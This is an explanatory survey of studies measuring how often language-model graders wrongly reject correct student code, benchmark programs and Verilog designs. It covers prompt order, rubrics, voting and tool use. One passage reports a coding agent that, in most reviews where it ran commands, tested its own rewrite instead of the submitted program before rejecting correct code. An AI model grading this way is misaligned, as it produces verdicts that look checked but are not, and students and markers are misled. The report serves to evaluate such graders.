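Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a verdict, a confidence score and a short reason, in that order. An alternative prompt put the reason first and told the model to trace the design's signals, operators and timing step by step. Mahmud also tested each change alone to separate their effects. The table gives averages for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 114 correct and 114 buggy designs.

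| What the model writes | Accuracy | Correct rejected | Buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 73.5% | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 72.2% | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 81.4% | 28.1% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 86.7% | 17.8% | 8.8% |

Moving the short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points. Asking for a trace after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about a point, but asking for the trace first raised accuracy by about 5 points. The reason-first prompt also led to the right verdict in all 15 cases where a model's explanation had contradicted its verdict.

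Some of the change was leniency, since with the full reason-first prompt GPT-4.1 accepted 8.8% of the buggy designs, up from 1.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini accepted 14.0%, up from 2.6%. But GPT-4.1's false-rejection rate fell much more, from 58.8% to 19.3%, so it also became better at telling correct designs from buggy ones. Gemma's false-rejection rate fell from 38.6% to 15.8% with no increase in false acceptances.

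These averages overstate what most models would gain, because Mahmud ran the two extra tests only on the three models that had improved most with the combined prompt. The models that already reasoned at length hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B mainly became more lenient. Its rejection rate for correct designs fell by 12 percentage points, but its acceptance rate for buggy ones rose by 10, so its accuracy barely changed.

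The order of the output can explain why Jin and Chen's requests for explanations didn't help GPT-4o, but not why they did so much harm. In their experiment, asking GPT-4o for an explanation raised false rejections on HumanEval by 32 points, while in Mahmud's, asking for a trace after the verdict raised them by only about a point on average. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since even Mahmud's standard prompt asked for a short reason.

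The wording of the longer prompts may have suggested that the code was faulty. Jin and Chen think models asked to justify and repair code start to assume it contains a defect. They also acknowledge that a longer prompt can imply different standards, for example by encouraging comments on good practice or speed. Farrag mentions that AI assistants' tendency to go along with the premise of a request could also be a cause. A prompt might trigger this tendency if two of its three steps are about what is wrong with the program.

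Jin and Chen tested only one wording of each prompt, and they warn that small changes in phrasing or layout could change the results. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would show how much the request for an explanation or a fix affected GPT-4o's judgments, and how much the particular wording did.

Private reasoning doesn't seem to remove the effect. Farrag ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at high reasoning effort and the other five models mostly at their default reasoning settings, so at least some of them could probably reason before giving a verdict. All six still rejected more correct programs with Full than with Direct.

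Crupi and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for either a verdict alone or a verdict with a rationale, and found almost no difference. Its kappa (agreement with the tests beyond chance) was 0.17 in Java and 0.07 in Python with a rationale, and 0.16 and 0.05 without one. The two prompts that had the model reason before answering did slightly better on average, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.15 in Java and 0.10 and 0.11 in Python.

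This result doesn't rule out an effect like GPT-4o's. Kappa combines both kinds of error, so it can stay the same while a grader rejects more correct programs and accepts fewer wrong ones. Crupi and colleagues' paper gives separate error rates only for the prompt with the best agreement.

### Two prompts that put the analysis first

Jin and Chen (2025) proposed two prompts that do not ask for a fix. Both tell the model to analyse the requirement and the code before giving a verdict.

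With the Two-Phase Reflective prompt, the model first lists what the requirement obliges the code to do, including its inputs and outputs, edge cases and other conditions. It then checks the code against the list, marking each obligation "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and decides whether the code fulfils all the essential ones. For the earlier program that counts words with more than `n` letters, the list might include returning a number and excluding words with exactly `n` letters.

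The Behavioral Comparison prompt has the model summarise what the program should do, including in boundary cases. The model then describes what the code does and how its main steps work, and compares the two descriptions point by point.

The table gives the share of correct programs that each model accepted.

| Grader | Benchmark | Direct | Two-Phase Reflective | Behavioral Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
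| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| | MBPP | 63.7% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| | QuixBugs | 62.5% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| | MBPP | 66.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| | QuixBugs | 72.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| | MBPP | 56.9% | 66.1% | 62.7% |
| | QuixBugs | 80.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Compared with the Direct prompt, the new prompts raised acceptance in 14 of the 18 comparisons, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one, although Jin and Chen write that they did better for every model and dataset. The largest fall was 15 points, for GPT-4o on MBPP with the Two-Phase prompt. MBPP requirements are very short, so GPT-4o may have listed obligations that the task didn't contain, but Jin and Chen don't report whether it did.

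More importantly, Jin and Chen tested these prompts only on correct programs, so GPT-4o's rise from 52.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval could mean either that it became better at telling correct code from incorrect code or that it became more likely to accept any program. The Two-Phase prompt's final question, about "essential" obligations, might also encourage a grader to overlook small defects. Mahmud's results support this concern, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini accepted more buggy designs when they reasoned first.

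By 2026 Jin and Chen had a dataset that paired every correct program with a buggy one, but they used it to test a different remedy, running the grader's proposed fix. Giving GPT-4o those 737 buggy programs with the two 2025 prompts would have shown whether the model had become more accurate or only more lenient.

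## How do these graders do on students' own submissions?

In three studies of students' own programs, GPT-4 models rejected 21% to 37% of the correct programs but accepted no more than 9% of the incorrect ones. Beginners often write correct but unusual code, which gives a grader more chances to mistake it for wrong code.

### Two Java exercises in Munich

The earliest of these studies, *AI-enhanced Auto-correction of Programming Exercises*, tested GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4. In June 2023, Azaiz, Deckarm and Strickroth collected GPT-3.5's feedback on 49 submissions from the Java course at LMU Munich. One exercise was the loop that ends with "Boom!". The other asked for a queue, a list that adds values at the back and removes them from the front. Two researchers checked the programs by hand and found 23 correct and 26 incorrect.

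GPT-3.5 received each program three times, with the same open-ended prompt that GPT-4 Turbo later received. The researchers inferred its verdicts from its feedback, counting a response as a rejection if it identified errors and as an acceptance if it contained only suggestions.

The paper's headline figure is an accuracy of 73%, which hides how lopsided the errors were. GPT-3.5 rejected correct programs in 30 of 69 cases (43%) and accepted incorrect ones in 9 of 78 (12%). One of the correct programs it rejected had this loop:

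```java
while (i < 6) {
    System.out.println(2 * i - 1);
    i++;
}
```

If `i` starts at 1, the loop prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, as the task requires. GPT-3.5 told the student to change the condition to `i <= 10`, which would print odd numbers up to 19. In the queue exercise, it told a student to check whether the queue was empty before removing a value, although the program already did so.

In their 2024 study, Azaiz and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 55 submissions for the same two exercises and used unit tests to check which submissions were correct. The paper reports an accuracy of 84%, 11 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but no separate error rates. Its accuracy, precision and recall figures fit 19 correct and 36 incorrect submissions, although the shares in its text imply 20 correct ones. Assuming 19 were correct, GPT-4 Turbo still rejected correct programs in 20 of 57 cases (35%) and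 accepted incorrect ones in 7 of 108 (6%).

Some of the errors GPT-4 Turbo reported were real but harmless features of the code. For example, it reported possible memory leaks in queues that worked. It also often flagged missing starting values for variables that Java initialises automatically.

About 22% of the feedback contradicted itself or didn't match the corrected program that came with it. Some responses praised a submission as correct and then listed an error to fix. One both recommended and advised against getters and setters, small methods for reading and changing stored values. The typical response was 360 words long, so a beginner would have to find the contradiction in a page of text and then decide which statement to believe.

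The prompt may have caused some of the false rejections. Azaiz and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was better at spotting incorrect programs than correct ones because it was specifically asked to find errors.

### Asking for a yes or a no

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, asked for an explicit verdict on 514 answers to five Python problems from first-year computer science exams at the University of Barcelona. Of these answers, 276 passed a set of assertions and 238 failed. The prompt included the assertions and three sample programs with model feedback. The grader had to describe the program's steps and then answer YES or NO. If the answer was NO, it also had to list the problems and supply a corrected version.

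This order puts some reasoning before the verdict, and doing so reduced false rejections in Mahmud's hardware experiment. Going by the rates for the five problems, GPT-4 Turbo still rejected 103 of the 276 correct programs (37%) and accepted 21 of the 238 incorrect ones (9%). GPT-3.5 Turbo made more errors of both kinds, rejecting 128 correct programs (46%) and accepting 61 incorrect ones (26%).

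GPT-4 Turbo wrongly rejected between 21% and 74% of correct solutions, depending on the problem. In the problem with the highest rate, students had to rearrange a list so that values equal to a given number come first, then smaller values, then larger ones. The order within each group doesn't matter, so there can be several right answers. If the list is 5, 3, 8, 5, 1 and the number is 5, then 5, 5, 3, 1, 8 and 5, 5, 1, 3, 8 are both right. Many students also used recursion, where a function calls itself. Having several right answers or using recursion could make a correct solution harder to recognise, but the study didn't test the two separately.

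The labels are less certain for one of the other problems, which asked students to count the ones in a sorted list of zeros and ones. A program that didn't use the sorting to save time counted as wrong, but the assertions may not have checked this, so GPT-4 Turbo may have been right to reject some programs that passed. With this problem excluded, its false-rejection rate is 36% and its false-acceptance rate is 5%, so the overall result hardly changes.

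In *Assessing Large Language Models for Automated Feedback Generation*, Silva and Costa (2025) compared four models on 45 Python solutions to five assignments for beginners. An automated submission system had marked 19 correct and 26 incorrect. They prompted each model to act as a programming teacher, say whether the code was correct and give hints tied to line numbers.

The models' accuracy was between 84% and 89%, and almost all their mistakes were false rejections, meaning they marked correct solutions as wrong. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, rejected all four correct solutions to an exercise called "Simple Sum" because it wrongly classified their output format as breaking the rules. GPT-4o rejected three of the four and GPT-4 Turbo rejected two. These rates are rough because all 45 solutions came from five students, and changing the verdict on one correct program moves the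 false-rejection rate by five points.

| Submissions and grader | Correct / incorrect programs | Correct rejected | Incorrect accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMU Munich, GPT-3.5 | 23 / 26, three runs | 43% | 12% |
| LMU Munich, GPT-4 Turbo | 19 / 36, three runs | 35% | 6% |
| Barcelona, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 276 / 238 | 46% | 26% |
| Barcelona, GPT-4 Turbo | 276 / 238 | 37% | 9% |
| Silva and Costa, GPT-4o mini | 19 / 26 | 37% | 0% |
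| Silva and Costa, GPT-4o | 19 / 26 | 26% | 0% |
| Silva and Costa, GPT-4 Turbo | 19 / 26 | 21% | 4% |
| Silva and Costa, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19 / 26 | 26% | 4% |

GPT-4 models' false-rejection rates on student submissions are no higher than many of the rates on benchmark reference solutions, so students' unusual coding styles may matter less than expected. But the tasks and prompts differ too much for a firm comparison.

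GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in Barcelona was 76%, but at the same error rates it would drop to about 66% in a class where 90 of 100 students submitted correct work. It would wrongly fail about 34 of the 90 correct submissions and rightly fail about 9 of the 10 incorrect ones.

Classroom studies have found different patterns. *Automating Autograding* (Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny, 2024) summarises two earlier experiments with GPT-4. Bengtsson and Kaliff (2023) found that GPT-4 recognised 90% of correct Java submissions with the task instructions, but only 66% without them. Nilsson and Tuvstedt (2023) found that it agreed with teaching assistants on 75% of grades and was worse at identifying failing submissions than passing ones.

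### Do rubrics protect correct work?

Teachers often mark with a rubric, a list of what earns marks. A general rubric has headings, such as correctness and efficiency, that fit any task. A question-specific rubric assigns marks to the steps of one task, such as one mark for opening a file and another for skipping its first line.

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, compared these approaches on 230 Java submissions. Eighty were answers to a university exam question worth 35 marks, and 150 were solutions to 25 problems from a practice website. Two people agreed on the human marks. The researchers then calculated each method's "leniency":

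leniency = average of (model's mark − human mark) / maximum mark

A negative score means that the model was stricter than the human markers.

| What the grader received | Exam answers | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | −0.233 | −0.315 |
| General rubric, several models' marks combined | −0.071 | −0.098 |
| Specific rubric, several models' marks combined | −0.067 | +0.005 |
| Whole specific rubric, one model (GPT) | +0.082 | not reported |
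| Specific rubric, one point at a time | −0.329 | not reported |

Without a rubric, the grader gave exam answers about 8 fewer marks out of 35 than human markers did. Part of that gap comes from the method, which gave each function either full marks or none. A specific rubric brought the marks much closer to the human ones, but only when the model was given the whole rubric at once. When the model graded each point separately, students lost an average of 11.5 marks, even though the prompt asked it to be "liberal". Pathak and colleagues think a model given only one point tends to award zero unless the code meets that point completely.

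A grader with a leniency near zero may still mark down correct programs, because underrating good work and overrating bad work by the same amount would cancel out. Half of the practice solutions were correct, so one could calculate a false-rejection rate from the dataset, but the paper doesn't report it.

More direct evidence comes from an introductory Python course at the University of Turku. In *Large Language Model Performance in Automatic Assessment on an Introductory Programming Course*, Rytilahti, Kaila and Ingman gave GPT-4o the teachers' rubrics, which awarded up to 20 points for each week's pair of assignments. The average scores were close. In the first week, for example, the teachers averaged 18.6 points and GPT-4o averaged 17.7. But GPT-4o gave full marks in only about half of the 658 cases where the teachers did so over the four weeks.

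The researchers then had GPT-4o imitate a review board, in which a second role commented on the first review and a third set the final mark. This raised agreement on full marks to about two-thirds. They also tried o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on 100 submissions from the first week. It gave full marks to 77% of the submissions that teachers considered perfect, compared with 69% for GPT-4o's review board.

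Losing one point out of 20 is much less serious than failing, and some of GPT-4o's deductions were for errors the teacher had missed. Others were plainly wrong. For example, GPT-4o claimed that Python can't convert the text "+2" to a whole number, which it can. It also took points off a program that drew a snowman without eyes, although the instructions hadn't explicitly asked for them.

This paper came out in March 2026 but tested models from 2024, and the other classroom studies here used models from early 2025 or before. Newer models reject far fewer correct reference solutions, so they probably also make fewer of these mistakes, but we can't tell from these studies how many fewer.

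### Having GPT-4 write the tests

A model can also write the tests used to grade submissions. Alkafaween and colleagues tried this on 26 problems from an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. They gave GPT-4 each problem with a reference solution, and it listed unusual inputs and wrote tests for them. It also wrote code to generate about 100 random tests where possible. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs, so GPT-4 didn't have to predict them.

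The researchers ran students' programs on both GPT-4's tests and the instructors' tests. They accepted the result when the two suites agreed and otherwise reviewed the program themselves. After setting aside 1,051 unclear cases, they had 17,141 valid programs and 8,595 invalid ones.

GPT-4's tests rejected 1,234 of the valid programs (7.2%) and passed 23 of the invalid ones (0.3%). The instructors' tests rejected no valid programs but passed 1,260 invalid ones (15%). In an exercise on reversing a number's digits, for example, 789 programs passed the instructors' tests but failed GPT-4's on inputs such as 0 or 1000.

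Nearly all of the false rejections came from two problems where GPT-4 tested inputs that the requirement ruled out. One problem involved replacing the letters between two positions in a string. The requirement guaranteed that the positions would be valid and in order, but GPT-4 tested a negative position and a pair in the wrong order. About 93% of the valid programs for that problem failed. GPT-4's tests rejected no valid programs on 23 of the 26 problems.

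A simpler exercise shows how such a test fails correct programs. Suppose students must compare two different numbers and print which is larger. Both of these lines of C are correct:

```c
printf(first > second  ? "First" : "Second");
printf(first >= second ? "First" : "Second");
```

The two lines differ only if the numbers are equal, which the task rules out. If a test uses 7 and 7 anyway, the first line prints "Second" and the second line prints "First". The version that doesn't match the reference solution will fail.

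The 7.2% false-rejection rate leaves out some programs that would have failed in a real course. Of the unclear cases the researchers set aside, 1,011 had passed the instructors' tests but failed GPT-4's, often because the task didn't specify what to do with an unusual input. If these count as valid, the rate rises to 12.4%. The true rate could be higher, since nobody checked the programs that both suites rejected.

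Even so, these errors are easier to fix than those of a grader that judges each program separately. One bad test can fail almost a whole class, which a teacher is likely to notice, and deleting the test corrects every affected mark. A grader that judges programs separately scatters its wrong verdicts among students, so they are harder to spot and someone has to correct them one at a time.

### What a wrong rejection does to a learner

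There is a little evidence that students believe feedback that wrongly rejects correct code. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez showed four programs with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback to 11 students from the course, and told them the code might or might not contain errors. One program was correct, but the feedback described problems that didn't exist. Six of the ten students who reviewed it believed the feedback, and they rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

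Students also doubted accurate feedback, with only five of ten accepting a correct description of the errors in another program. Those who judged the feedback correctly had often run the code to check it. Some of those who were fooled said the feedback seemed "perfect".

The students were reviewing programs they had been given, so the survey doesn't show how a wrong rejection affects a student's confidence or later work. Azaiz and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that it could discourage students whose work is correct. They also say that an occasional false criticism may do little harm during practice if it makes a student think again, but that a mark has to be accurate.

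### Graders as an aid to human markers

A grader that rejects too much correct code but misses few errors could still help a human marker, who would check its rejections before any student lost marks. Grandel, Schmidt and Leach (2025), in *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments*, tried this in three courses at Vanderbilt University. For each item in a question-specific rubric, GPT-4 quoted the relevant code and marked it correct or incorrect. A person then reviewed the items it had flagged.

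GPT-4 wrongly flagged 392 of the 21,203 items that students had got right, or 1.8%. This rate is for single items, and a submission had about 13, so it isn't directly comparable with the other false-rejection rates, which are much higher. If false flags were independent, about 21% of fully correct submissions would get at least one.

About 29% of GPT-4's flags were false, so using them without review would have lowered many students' marks. On a sample of 40 submissions, GPT-4o raised half as many false flags as GPT-4, and both models caught all 30 mistakes.

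With GPT-4's help, markers spent about 87 seconds on each submission instead of six minutes, and had to check an average of 0.8 rubric items instead of 13. GPT-4 also found 519 mistakes that the introductory course's original markers had missed, but 355 of these were about comments in the code and only 25 were about what the program did.

Grandel and colleagues report that GPT-4 missed no mistakes, but they compared it against human marks that had been corrected with GPT-4's help. A mistake that both the marker and GPT-4 overlooked would not have counted as a miss. This matters because the time savings depend on trusting the items that GPT-4 doesn't flag.

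Tests can provide a similar safeguard without a person. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose running a course's tests alongside the grader and hiding its feedback whenever their verdicts differ. In Barcelona, this would have blocked all 103 of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false rejections. The tests would then determine whether a program passes, and the model would only explain why a program failed.

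## Do stronger models, votes or the ability to run code solve the problem?

Stronger models reject far fewer correct programs, and weaker ones improve when they can run the program they are grading. Voting adds little because graders tend to make the same mistakes.

### Graders from late 2026

The table gives the share of audited "correct" programs that each of Farrag's graders rejected. Farrag added the last two models after settling the design, to compare them with weaker models from the same families, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

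| Grader | Direct | Full |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | about 7% | 9.4% |

The stronger model in each family did much better by this measure. With the Full prompt, Opus rejected about a fifth as many programs as Haiku, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected half as many as Qwen 3.8 Flash. Switching from Direct to Full raised the stronger models' rejection rates by only about 2 points, compared with about 8 for the weaker models.

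But Opus's and GLM's low rejection rates partly reflect defects they missed. Since 79 of the 424 programs turned out to be defective, a perfect grader would have rejected 19% of them. Opus rejected only about 16 programs with the Full prompt, so it must have accepted at least 63 of the defective ones. GLM rejected about 8 with the Direct prompt, so it must have accepted at least 71.

Similarly, GPT-6 Luna's 24.8% may include many justified rejections. Luna rejected about 105 programs with the Direct prompt. Even if these included all 79 defective programs, it also rejected about 26 of the other 345, or 7.5%. GLM can't have rejected more than 8 of those 345, or 2.3%. Luna therefore rejects more correct code than GLM, but the gap could be much smaller than the one in the table. Farrag's paper gives adjudicated rates only for the six main graders together.

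### Twelve graders on hardware designs

Mahmud's RTLReviewBench has 114 pairs of modules, small hardware designs written in Verilog. The two modules in each pair share a specification, but in simulation the correct one passes its testbench (the hardware equivalent of a test suite) and the buggy one fails. In 97 pairs, the buggy module is a language model's failed attempt, and in the other 17, engineers inserted the bug by hand.

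Mahmud tested 12 models as graders in November 2026, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice because it ran with and without extended thinking. Each model saw one module at a time, could abstain from giving a verdict, and was told not to repair the code.

The last column gives the median length of each model's correct answers in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Grader | Correct rejected | Buggy accepted | Both in pair judged correctly | Answer length |
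|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% | 477 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1.8% | 2.6% | 94.7% | 555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 93.9% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 87.7% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 1.8% | 84.2% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 2.6% | 82.5% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 69.3% | 70 |
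| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 3.5% | 57.9% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 2.6% | 45.6% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 40.4% | 79 |

Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differ mainly in how often they reject correct code. GPT-4.1 caught 112 of the 114 buggy modules but rejected 67 of the 114 correct ones.

The models missed real bugs more often than planted ones. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 checks and the planted one in 9 of 504. They rejected the correct modules about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%).

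Larger and more expensive models don't reliably do better. Mahmud classes Haiku 5.5 as a budget model and Sonnet 4.6 as a flagship, yet Sonnet rejected over six times as many correct modules. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-5.4 rejected about twice as many correct modules as gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, as expected. Some of these comparisons mix generations, since Haiku 5.5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6. Farrag's comparison of Opus and Haiku, which came from the same release, is better evidence that a stronger model helps.

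In these results, answer length predicts a model's false-rejection rate better than price does. The five models with the highest rates typically answered in under 100 tokens, while the other seven typically used at least 384. This fits Mahmud's finding that models made fewer false rejections when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but the long-answer models may also be better in other ways. Haiku's false-rejection rate, however, was the same with and without extended thinking.

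The short-answer models were also overconfident. Gemma reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules but misjudged about a fifth of them, so a human marker couldn't use its confidence scores to decide which rejections to check.

### Why Haiku's two rates differ

Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of Mahmud's correct modules (2 of 114) but 10.8% of Farrag's correct programs with the Direct prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is roughly 0.2% to 6%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

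Label quality probably explains much of the difference. In Mahmud's study, one of Haiku's two rejections was of the module that contradicts its specification and that all 12 models rejected, so Haiku made only one apparent mistake. In Farrag's study, correcting the labels lowered the average Direct rate for the six graders from 10.6% to 3.7%. If Haiku's rate fell in proportion, it would be about 4%, within the interval for the hardware result.

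The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Farrag's graders rejected 14.5% of the Java programs with the Direct prompt but 5.5% of the Python programs for HumanEval, so the same model's rejection rate can vary considerably with the material. Most of Mahmud's designs came from a public benchmark whose reference solutions may have been in the models' training data. The prompts and sampling settings differed too, and nobody has tested Haiku on both sets of programs under the same conditions.

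### Do thinking models judge code better?

*CodeJudgeBench* compares thinking models, which reason at length before answering, with models that don't. The graders judged solutions to programming-contest problems written by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each grader saw one correct and one incorrect solution and chose the better one. Most were told to write their own answer first. Each grader judged every pair in both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

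On 2,103 pairs of programs, the thinking models Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% and 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are not thinking models, scored 58% and 53%. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, scored 71%, compared with 57% for a much larger model that Meta had trained specifically as a judge, and Claude 4 Opus scored 76%, slightly below the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet.

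These scores measure how often a grader picks the correct program when told that one of the two is better. They aren't acceptance rates, because a grader that would reject both programs can still pick the correct one. When the researchers had ten models score each program separately from 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect programs got the same score 37% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Changing the order of the programs in a pair changed some models' accuracy by up to 14%.

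In Mahmud's comparison, GPT-4.1 saw each correct module beside its buggy version and could answer "neither". It answered "neither" in 40 of 228 comparisons, although one of the two modules was always labelled correct. Markers usually have no second program to compare, so testing the model on one program at a time is closer to the real task.

### Why votes add so little

If a grader's mistakes were random, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict would remove many of them. GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of the correct hardware modules. If five votes each had an independent 28.9% chance of being wrong, the majority would reject about 15%. But when Mahmud collected five answers to each question at a higher temperature, the majority rejected 29.8%.

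Voting did not improve accuracy for any of the three models, and lowered it by at most 1.3 points. The votes were far from independent. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict all five times on 93% of the 228 modules, and on 28 modules all five verdicts were wrong. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave five identical verdicts about 94% of the time.

Farrag's data suggest that rejections of supposedly correct code are less stable than other verdicts. Of 167 such rejections that Farrag happened to sample twice, 28 (17%) became acceptances. A teacher could therefore require two rejections before failing a student, but Farrag didn't test this rule. The rule would also pass any incorrect program that the grader rejected only once, and some of the reversed rejections may have been justified.

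Mahmud tested majority votes among three models from different companies, which might be expected to make different mistakes. A trio chosen using part of the data was 97.4% accurate on the rest, the same as Haiku alone. The best trio picked after seeing the results reached 98.2%, but it rejected 2.6% of correct modules, slightly more than Haiku did.

Other research on model judges helps explain this result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

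effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three judges, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. This number measures how much information the extra judges add, not how accurate their vote will be. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation on a general benchmark of paired responses, so it may differ for code grading. Two other studies also found that judging panels gained very little. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller models on right-or-wrong judgments, the best of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by only 0.06 points. The nine-model panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) didn't meaningfully beat its best member either.

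Disagreement between models may be more useful than their majority verdict. In Mahmud's study, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those shared verdicts were right. A team could then run simulations on only the other nine. But these were two of the best models on the benchmark, so a pair chosen before seeing the results might do worse.

### An agent that tested its own rewrite

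Farrag also tried Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra as its model. He gave it the Full prompt and let it run Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2% (95% confidence interval 12.7% to 25.3%). The six main graders rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs without running any code.

The logs show that the agent rarely tested the program it was judging. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the submitted program with its own version and ran only that. It ran the submitted program in one review, and in the other two every attempt to run a program failed. The difference looks like this:

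```python
assert rewrite([0, 1, 2], 0, 2) == 3      # tests the agent's own version
assert submitted([0, 1, 2], 0, 2) == 3    # tests the program being graded
```

If the first line passes, the agent's version works on that input. The submitted program may work too, so that pass is no reason to reject it.

The agent ran no commands in any of the 117 reviews that ended in acceptance. The Full prompt probably encouraged it to run code only when rejecting a program, since the prompt asks for a corrected program only after a NO. The agent may have decided to reject first and then used Python to check its fix.

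This experiment doesn't show that access to tools raises false rejections. The agent ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not one of the six graders, and Farrag didn't test that model without tools. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, rejected 16.8% of these programs without tools, a rate well within the agent's confidence interval. Farrag tested only one agent at one setting, and some of the agent's 26 rejections may have been justified.

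### Agents that test the submitted program

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it compares the same models with and without tools. Its benchmark has 900 C++ programs, written by people and language models, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. A third of the programs pass the official tests. With tools, the grader could write and run its own tests but couldn't see the official ones or a reference solution. If it rejected a program, it normally had to supply code that generated an input on which the program failed.

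The table gives acceptance rates for two models. The rates for wrong programs are estimates from the published precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct.

| Grader and problems | Correct accepted, no tools | Correct accepted, tools | Wrong accepted, no tools | Wrong accepted, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, easier | 51% | 82% | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, harder | 25% | 61% | 13% | 21% |
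| DeepSeek V4 Flash, easier | 83% | 100% | 29% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, harder | 51% | 86% | 22% | 25% |

With tools, both models accepted more correct programs and fewer wrong ones on the easier problems. On the harder problems, they accepted many more correct programs but also slightly more wrong ones. The models also wrote more when they had tools, so the tools weren't the only difference. Qwen's output on the harder problems rose from about 11,000 tokens per program to 70,000.

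Testing can support a decision to accept a program, as in one example from a version of Qwen that Deng and colleagues trained for this task. The submitted program had to update a grid of numbers and report the largest sum in any square of a given size. The grader wrote a slow but simple solution, compared the two programs on 100,000 random inputs and found no difference. It then checked that the submitted program was fast enough on a large input, and accepted it. Such testing can prove a program wrong by finding one valid input on which it fails, but it can't prove that the program is correct.

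A stronger model without tools could still do better than a weaker one with them. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 80% of correct programs and only about 4% of wrong ones by reading alone. Its output cost about 29 cents per program, compared with 3 cents for DeepSeek with tools.

*MExAS* (2026) describes a larger search in which Claude Opus 5.5 directed Haiku 5.5 agents to read 6,109 contest submissions and test the doubtful ones. One submission was supposed to calculate how many four-seat taxis are needed for several groups of children if each group must stay together. It divided the total number of children by four. An agent tried groups of 3, 3 and 2, which need three taxis, but the program's method gives two.

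The search found 96% of the submissions that had failed on the contest site, but 207 of the 501 it flagged (41%) had passed. If nearly all the unflagged submissions had also passed, the false-rejection rate was only about 4%. The share of wrong flags was still high because failing submissions were rare.

### When the agent's tests are wrong

Running code doesn't help if the agent tests for something the task doesn't require. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check other agents' work. These programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. On 47 software-repair tasks, they accepted 40% of valid solutions on average.

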